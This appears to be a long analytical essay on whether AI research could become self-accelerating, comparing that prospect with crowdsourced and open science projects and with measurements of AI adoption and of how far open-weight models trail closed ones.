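In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion haven't met their burden of proof. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, after inflation; by the 2000s they got less than one. Productivity in chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by adding far more money and people.

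These examples show that β is above zero, which is already part of the equation. Thorstad's own figures for chips suggest that β was below λ, which is the condition that matters. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort rose about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That makes r about 5, but chip research didn't grow explosively because the chips weren't doing the research.

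Thorstad's figures do weaken the argument of Bostrom, who had assumed that roughly constant design effort produced the doublings. Harris, who summarised the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, also reports a stronger objection. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times, yet computers plainly didn't become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in performance.

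This means that φ may be well below 1 in the equation. Measuring S by the number of AI researchers may not avoid the problem. Doubling their number doubles research effort by definition, but Good's argument was about better machines rather than more of them, and many extra researchers may not be able to do what one better researcher could.

A reader of Harris's summary replied that standard growth models include strong diminishing returns and still produce runaway growth if AI can do most work and output can buy more AI. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad listed diminishing returns as one of his reasons for doubt, not as a decisive one, and that he asked for an argument strong enough to outweigh those reasons. Another reader asked what evidence would count, other than the explosion itself.

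Estimates of r are a reasonable answer to that last question because researchers can make them in advance. But they describe the past, and Thorstad is right that an explosion can't get far unless the trend lasts. He recalls a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had, but in 2026 it is about eight billion.

### What research needs besides researchers

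Setting R equal to S also assumes that researchers are the only input to research. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any person appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday in February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. To learn how cells age, the AI would need experiments on living things, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles.

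Kelly was arguing against a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold within hours and has nanotechnology within days. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, made a major advance in predicting protein structures, but it had learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Kelly was therefore right that an AI would need experimental data, but perhaps too pessimistic about how much it could do with them.

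His argument is strong against the prediction of a cure for ageing by the end of the week, but weaker against Good's loop. AI researchers mostly experiment on software, which runs as fast as the chips allow, though they may run short of chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this shortage would be by estimating how easily laboratories can replace research compute with thinking, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

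Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at what happened as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought much more compute per employee, which suggests that compute and labour can replace each other, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. But the best models grew enormously over the same years, so an experiment close to full size became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

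The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training its models. When they calculated compute prices differently in one check, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible. They nevertheless describe their results as much the same in all of their checks.

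A crowd runs into the same shortage of chips sooner, because most volunteers have few. They can still do a lot with small experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the nonprofit METR estimates that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, though it calls the estimate very uncertain. At that rate, the whole 33-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's full-time work.

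However, small experiments may miss many important improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that better algorithms made training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. If so, some of the best ideas are useful only to people who can afford to train large models, and a crowd would have trouble recognising them.

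AI may also be good at only some of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. Progress is quick until the robot has picked everything it can reach. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before.

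Tadepalli is more optimistic here. He starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research that only people could do before. He calculates that this is easily fast enough to keep people from holding up an explosion, and that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. But he extrapolates from 96 test tasks to all AI research, and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

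### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added more people or chips. They avoid asking whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because people use the term for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They trace how an improvement in AI leads to further improvement, and multiply the strength of each link in this loop. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

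They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many tests. One link is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year. Another is the effect of better algorithms on the score, which rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The third is how much a better model adds to research effort, and almost nobody has data on it. For the product of the three links to exceed 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

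The closest thing to a measurement is a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so this average may understate what the latest model adds.

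The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the surveyed gain would already exceed. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is rising faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

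In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The 9% figure is useful mainly for identifying which measurements would change the answer.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay narrow. AI could keep getting better at tasks with quick, clear results, such as making code run faster, while improving only slowly at messier work that matters more to the economy. Kelly would then be right about most of the world, even during an explosion in AI software.

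Cunningham and colleagues leave another feedback loop, through money, out of their calculation. A company with a better AI model can earn more or attract more investors, and then buy more chips to train the next one. A project that gives its software away doesn't automatically get this loop. This is a problem for the hope in *The Open Source Singularity* that money would matter less and less, because in this growth model money buys chips, the one input that better programming tools can't supply.

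### One project or many

We cannot tell from a high value of r who would own the improved software. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about this in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that machines might one day surpass people and that growth could then become much faster. Yudkowsky expected the growth to happen inside a single project, which might go from unremarkable to unbeatable in weeks. Hanson expected it to spread across many projects that bought, sold and copied one another's improvements.

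Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory demonstrated the computer mouse and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Yet his laboratory didn't pull far ahead of everyone else, and other organisations took up its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak, because a mouse helps a programmer a little but doesn't change the programmer's brain. In the equation, φ was far below 1. That explains why Engelbart's tools didn't produce explosive growth, but it doesn't show that the gains from a stronger loop would stay within one organisation.

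Yudkowsky thought AI projects might not share their improvements. Two systems might have such different designs that neither could use the other's improvements, and a project with a large lead would have little need to sell anything. Hanson thought that an AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge and many specialised tools, so a project that could get them from everyone would beat one that had to make its own. He therefore expected designs that made sharing easy to win.

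So far, the evidence on compatibility favours Hanson. Most leading laboratories build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and a technique that works in one laboratory often works in another. But Yudkowsky could still be right about who ends up ahead, even if laboratories can copy one another, because the value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is improving.

Suppose that rivals can copy everything the leader does, but six months late. In the r = 2 example, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good as theirs in month 6, five times as good in month 36 and about 50 times as good in month 40. If r = 0.7, the same delay makes the leader's software 1.5 times as good in month 6 and 1.2 times as good in month 36. Rivals would have to copy faster and faster to keep the gap from widening in an explosion, but would not need to speed up without one. Dario Amodei, the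 chief executive of Anthropic, seems to have the explosive case in mind when he says, in a remark that Whitfill and Wu quote, that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, but it expects an explosion that includes chip manufacture to spread power across many industries and countries. This fits Hanson's reasoning, since a project has to trade for whatever it can't make itself. The compute bottleneck therefore affects ownership as well as speed. If thinking can't replace chips, the leader has to keep buying them from manufacturers that can also sell to its rivals.

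## What crowds and open projects have achieved

The growth equation treats a crowd as an amount of research effort whose boost fades over time, but we can't use it to identify which problems crowds are good at. Better evidence comes from contests where organisers timed crowds or scored them against experts, and from open projects that recorded how they divided the work. Crowds have solved some hard problems quickly, but mostly problems of a particular kind that AI is also good at.

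### Balloons and gene sequences

On 5 December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, tethered ten red balloons in parks across the country and offered $40,000 to the first person to report all ten locations. A senior intelligence analyst had called the problem "impossible". A team from the MIT Media Lab solved it in 8 hours and 52 minutes, according to DARPA's project report (2010).

The MIT team reached almost 5,400 people in about 36 hours by promising them shares of the prize. Whoever found a balloon would get $2,000, the finder's recruiter $1,000, that person's recruiter $500, and so on up the chain. Because each payment is half the one before, the total for one balloon stays below $4,000, and ten balloons can't cost more than the prize. *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, by Pan, Cebrian and colleagues, presents this scheme as the team's winning strategy.

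The payments probably helped, but so did publicity. CNN featured the MIT team on the day of the contest. George Hotz, a hacker with almost 50,000 Twitter followers, announced his own attempt only an hour before the launch and still located eight balloons, four through his followers and four by trading with other teams. One contest with one winner can't separate the effect of the payments from the effect of being well known.

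Finding the balloons required no invention. The harder job was rejecting false reports, because some teams spread fake sightings to confuse their rivals, and someone in Michigan launched a decoy balloon with a person posing as a DARPA official beside it. Teams examined photographs, compared the sender's internet address with the reported location, or sent a trusted member to look. Checking failed for one team in a later DARPA contest, held in 2011, to reassemble shredded documents. The team, from the University of California, San Diego, opened its puzzle to volunteers, and saboteurs moved pieces that others had placed correctly. A small team that had worked in private won the prize.

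Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School and his colleagues tested whether a crowd could invent something through a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. They published the results in 2013. Each T cell, a type of immune cell, assembles the gene for its receptor by cutting and joining pieces of DNA, and contestants had to write a program that could identify those pieces from the finished sequence. The prizes totalled $6,000. Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted programs, and 30 of the entries beat MegaBLAST, a standard program from the US National Institutes of Health. *Changing the rules of the game*, a short survey of research by crowds, reports that some entries were more than 1,000 times as fast as existing techniques and that some came close to the highest accuracy possible on the test data.

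The programmers didn't need to know any biology. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* reports that in later contests of this type, too, the gains came from people outside the field. But specialists had done a lot of work before the outsiders started. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* describes how organisers prepared a contest to speed up PLINK, a program that looks for links between genes and disease. They pulled one routine out of about 98,000 lines of code, restated the problem as general mathematics, and supplied test data. Entries scored points for speed, provided their results matched PLINK's to within 0.1%.

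Somebody had to know which routine was worth speeding up and how to recognise a right answer. These contests are good evidence that outsiders can solve a problem once experts have defined it, but much weaker evidence that a crowd could have chosen the problem.

### Mathematics in public

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that a large group might find a proof together, even though each step of a proof depends on the ones before. The first project, which he called Polymath, looked for a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which can be pictured in terms of noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If any fixed share of the squares is marked, even 1%, the marked squares must include a complete line, provided the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another field.

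Gowers asked people to post ideas as they had them, even half-formed ones, so that others could see what was right or wrong with them. After 37 days he announced that the group had probably succeeded. He and the physicist Michael Nielsen later counted 27 contributors and about 800 substantive comments, totalling 170,000 words. Gowers and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, were among the most active. Other Polymath projects had mixed results. One improved a famous bound on the gaps between prime numbers, while another never settled its problem, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

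Twenty-seven people is a small crowd, but a much larger one would have been hard to use. Anyone who joined late had to read the equivalent of a long book, and moderators had to review each contribution and fit it in with the rest.

Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, used a computer to check contributions. It studied magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set, as addition does with whole numbers. Magmas can obey various laws, such as the commutative law, under which the order of the two members makes no difference. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and aimed to determine, for every ordered pair, whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. A single counterexample proves that it need not. For instance, taking the average of two numbers is commutative but not associative, so the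 commutative law doesn't imply the associative one.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people answered all 22,028,942 of these questions in under seven months. Contributors mostly worked on methods, because a good method could settle thousands of questions at once. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to trust a stranger's proof. Anyone could claim an open task, and a script stopped two people from claiming the same one.

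The work was less uniform than the total suggests. The Lean files prove 597,582 of the answers, or about 2.7%, and other programs derive the rest from those. Automated provers settled huge numbers of easy questions. Perhaps two dozen other questions each needed their own construction, and the hardest of these took several months and just over 4,000 lines of code. Bolan and colleagues say they picked the goal because it suited crowdsourcing, so their success doesn't show that fifty volunteers could take on any problem in mathematics.

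In the balloon hunt, the programming contests and the equations project, people could work without waiting for one another, and wrong answers were fairly easy to reject. These projects also relied on a few people who did far more than the rest, by designing the reward scheme, writing the winning program or finding the difficult counterexamples. Polymath fit this pattern least, because its ideas depended on one another and only people could judge them. It was also the smallest project.

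### Protein structure

A crowd, a company and several open groups have all worked on protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which strongly influences what the protein does. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, needed more computing power to predict these shapes, so his laboratory asked volunteers to run its program on their home computers. A screen saver showed the protein folding. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say the computer wasn't doing it very well and they could do better. The laboratory and computer scientists at the university turned the task into an online game, Foldit, which gives higher scores for more stable shapes.

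In 2011 Foldit players worked on an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had X-ray data from crystals of the enzyme but had failed for over a decade to work out its structure. X-ray detectors record how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction, but not the phase, which is how the peaks of the scattered waves line up, and nobody can calculate the structure without it. A roughly correct model can supply approximate phases. The players produced one within three weeks, and crystallographers used it to solve the structure, which they described in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*. They didn't have to take the players' model on trust, because a bad one wouldn't have fitted the X-ray data.

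*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a competition in which trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic programs built models of a yeast protein from experimental data. A team of Foldit players built the most accurate model, once the organisers had removed the parts of the protein that have no fixed shape. The contest covered only one protein, so it shows that players could beat specialists but not that they usually would.

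DeepMind then overtook all of them at predicting structures. In 2020 it entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. It could usually predict a structure in minutes or hours, whereas the players had needed three weeks and a great deal of skill for a single enzyme.

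Protein prediction suited a machine for some of the same reasons it had suited a crowd. Researchers could score answers objectively and had plenty of correct ones for it to learn from. They had deposited about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that opened in 1971. DeepMind made the discovery, but it relied on fifty years of shared data and a contest that other scientists ran.

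DeepMind published AlphaFold's code in 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, began releasing predicted protein structures. By 2022 anyone could download more than 200 million of them, covering nearly every known protein, under a licence that allowed commercial use. A biologist with no special hardware could look up in seconds a shape that might once have taken a doctoral student years to find.

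Foldit survived by changing its puzzles. Baker says players moved from predicting protein structures to designing new proteins. They have also been correcting structures that laboratories already published, and according to *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, this series of puzzles is expected to continue.

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, were less open with AlphaFold 3, which they described in a paper in May 2024. The new version could predict how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules, which made it more valuable commercially. The companies withheld the code and offered a website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. Scientists protested that they couldn't check or build on the work. In November DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use only, and gave the model's parameters only to academics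 who applied for them.

By then others were reproducing it. That same month a team at MIT released Boltz-1, which came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, under a licence that permits any use. The start-up Chai Discovery and the Chinese company ByteDance also built similar models and made them open. These were small expert teams with a lot of computing power, not crowds like Foldit's, and they had a detailed paper to work from. When Isomorphic Labs announced a stronger system in February 2026, it reported the results but not how the system worked, so rivals had much less to copy.

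One company developed AlphaFold and released 200 million of its predictions for free, and people everywhere used them. Neither the view that crowds make the big discoveries nor the view that companies keep their discoveries to themselves explains this well. But the company decided how much to share, and it seems to have shared less as the drug business became more important.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

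Mathematics went through a similar change in 2026, but much faster. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased AI model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean.

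| | First Polymath project | Equational Theories Project | OpenAI's manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 27 people | Over 50 people, with automated provers | An unreleased AI model |
| Result | A new proof of one theorem | Answers to 22,028,942 small questions | 372 groups of results |
| Effort | 37 days | Under seven months | On average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
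| What outsiders could see | Every comment, including failed ideas | The code and the discussion | Manuscripts and summaries of some of the model's reasoning |
| How the proofs were checked | Contributors read them, then journal referees | Lean | Lean for about 42% of main results |

The three hours don't include training the model, but the difference in effort is still very large. The difference in openness also matters. People who read the Polymath comments could see which approaches had failed and why. OpenAI released its manuscripts under an open licence but did not release the model or the prompts. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell what sort of problem it cannot solve.

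OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. It isn't clear who found the mistakes. Infobae says that experts detected the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

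Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it could also be low because few people have read the papers. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about those without Lean proofs. Checking them is slow, partly because many are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. By late November, seven weeks after the release, nobody had verified the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes a number theorist who found the result useful in his own work but didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

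The people who built the Polymath proof understood it by the time they had finished. Mathematicians now face a new problem, because a model can produce a proof in an afternoon that takes a specialist weeks to follow, and the number of specialists is limited.

Lean removes part of the burden. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, separately from OpenAI's manuscripts. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Dozens of volunteers compiled it on their own machines and ran several independent checking programs on the result, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could be sure that it proved the right statement because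 the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a free library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted the wording.

The discovery came from inside a company, and an open community confirmed it in about a day with tools it had spent years building. Explaining the proof will take longer. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and researchers are trying to produce a shorter version that specialists can follow.

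A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the paper and found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's, so a reader couldn't learn from the paper how the verified proof works.

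People also have to decide whether a proven statement is the one they cared about. In October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists mathematically. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code but kept a 1,147-page explanation private. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem specifically excludes. If that is right, the computer's check was sound but OpenAI's description was misleading. The post also says that other groups used AI agents to write public explanations of the code within hours, so keeping the original explanation private achieved very little.

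### What AI has done to open communities

Polymath depended on people posting unfinished ideas, and mathematicians now have a reason not to, because an AI company could use those ideas to reach a result first. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its solution. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that roughly 10,000 AI agents working at once reached the result in about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars.

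Tao concluded from this that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if even a rumour about someone's research can set off a huge AI effort to finish it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). That would be a serious loss for open mathematics, which Tao has done more than almost anyone to organise. Credit is also a problem, because it is most of what volunteers get for their work. According to Scientific American, experts who read another set of OpenAI results in August found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

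In mathematics there is so far more fear than data, but the data are better for programming, where something similar has already happened. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had learned partly from public websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. It also used mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then much worse at mathematics than at code, though they would make a poor comparison now. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites.

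INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that the quality of posts, judged by users' feedback, hardly changed, which suggests that chatbots displaced good posts as well as bad ones. The number of posts about Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used programming languages, fell by more than the site's average.

That early drop now looks small. Users asked about 200,000 questions a month at Stack Overflow's peak in 2014 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025, a fall of about 98%. AI isn't the only cause, since the number of questions had been falling for years before ChatGPT and newcomers had long complained that moderators closed their questions. But unfriendliness alone probably wouldn't have caused such a fast decline.

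Programmers may well be better off asking a chatbot, which answers in seconds and doesn't dismiss their question as a duplicate. But answers on Stack Overflow were public, so other people with the same problem could find them and correct them. A chatbot's answer normally stays between the user and the company, which can learn from millions of these conversations. An open project that wants to train its own model has fewer new public answers to use.

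Wikipedia has held up much better. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, after improving its detection of bots that pass as people. It blamed AI summaries in search results and younger people's preference for video. The figure measures reading rather than editing, and anyone can still read the articles. The Foundation worries about recruitment, since most editors and donors start as readers, and people who read Wikipedia's facts in a chatbot's answer don't see the edit button.

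AI companies have made the site more expensive to run. In April 2025 the Foundation said that the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots that collect material for AI. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the Foundation's servers don't keep ready. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay for faster, more convenient access to its articles, which still depend on volunteers.

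## How AI spreads and who controls the strongest models

AI companies trained their models partly on what volunteers wrote, and the volunteers could get something comparable back if the models spread widely. How far they have spread depends on which gap one measures. One gap is the delay between a model's release and its use in ordinary work. Another is the difference between the strongest model that a company sells and the strongest that anyone can download. A third is between a few companies and everyone else, since those companies have far more chips and can use models that nobody outside has seen. These gaps can move in opposite directions, and a country where every office uses AI might still rent all of it from two companies.

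### How fast organisations adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think organisations determine how fast AI spreads. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They reject forecasts of a "fast takeoff" and see no use in picturing the world beyond the gradual change they describe.

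The spread of AI can be divided into invention, innovation and diffusion, which a review on the legal site Jotwell illustrates with examples from law. Training a new language model is invention, and using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation. Diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool, and they may first have to retrain staff and decide who is liable for its mistakes.

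In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares the spread of AI to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the building around small motors, one for each machine. He also argues that slow adoption holds back invention, because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because their developers needed experience on real roads.

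The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had recently used it to produce goods or services, and two years later about 10% said so. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any part of the business, which immediately raised the share. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to summer 2026. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031. The survey counts a bakery with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher than the share of firms that use it.

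Individuals have adopted AI much faster. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Narayanan responds by counting hours instead of people. According to his slides, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours are spent using it. If people are 25% more productive in those hours, labour productivity would rise by between 0.125% and 0.875%. Hours were a fair measure for chatbots, but they are a worse one for AI agents, which can work through the night without taking up anyone's working hours.

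Programmers have adopted AI more than most people, so their work is a good place to see what happens after adoption. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million sets of changes on GitHub. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that the country's lead over others is modest and shrinking.

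More code doesn't necessarily mean more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with records of when they used AI tools, and compared developers who took up a tool with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

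They attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, the measure Whitfill and Wu applied to thinking and chips, is 0.25. If a release needs equal parts of each kind of effort, the standard formula implies that multiplying the AI's part by 2.8 raises output by 24%, while multiplying it by a million raises output by only 26%. Faster coding soon stops helping if nobody has time to test the code or decide whether it is worth releasing.

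Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Total usage is a harsh test, since people have limited time for apps and a good app that replaces a bad one leaves the total unchanged. Still, it is hard to find evidence of an economic revolution in these results.

So far the evidence on ordinary organisations mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It is a weaker guide to the future, because an organisation can remove a human bottleneck by giving that job to AI too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Her reasoning is sound, because change that starts slowly can still speed up later.

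AI companies are also an exception to the argument about adoption, because they can use their own models for research without waiting for law firms to change their habits. If Good's loop ran inside one laboratory, the Census survey might show nothing unusual for months.

Slow adoption is also a problem for crowdsourced designs. *The Crowdsourcing Shortcut* says that free designs will soon meet people's needs, but a medical scanner built from a free design needs approval from the same hospital committees as an expensive one.

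### How far open-weight models trail

An organisation that adopts AI can rent a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch AI measured the lag as the time since the best model of any kind last scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model.

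Six months seems a better central estimate of the lag than four. For the four-month figure, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that was probably worse could count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag was six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

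Several other measurements exist, and they don't all test the same skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first reached a given open model's score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests how well models can break into computer systems. It compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also tests them on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

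| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | About 7 months |

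Open models have been catching up on cyber tasks, where AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. They do better on short tasks than on the long simulated attack, though AISI considers the long attack weaker evidence because it has few simulations of that kind. The furniture test is also small, with 60 photographs of three builds.

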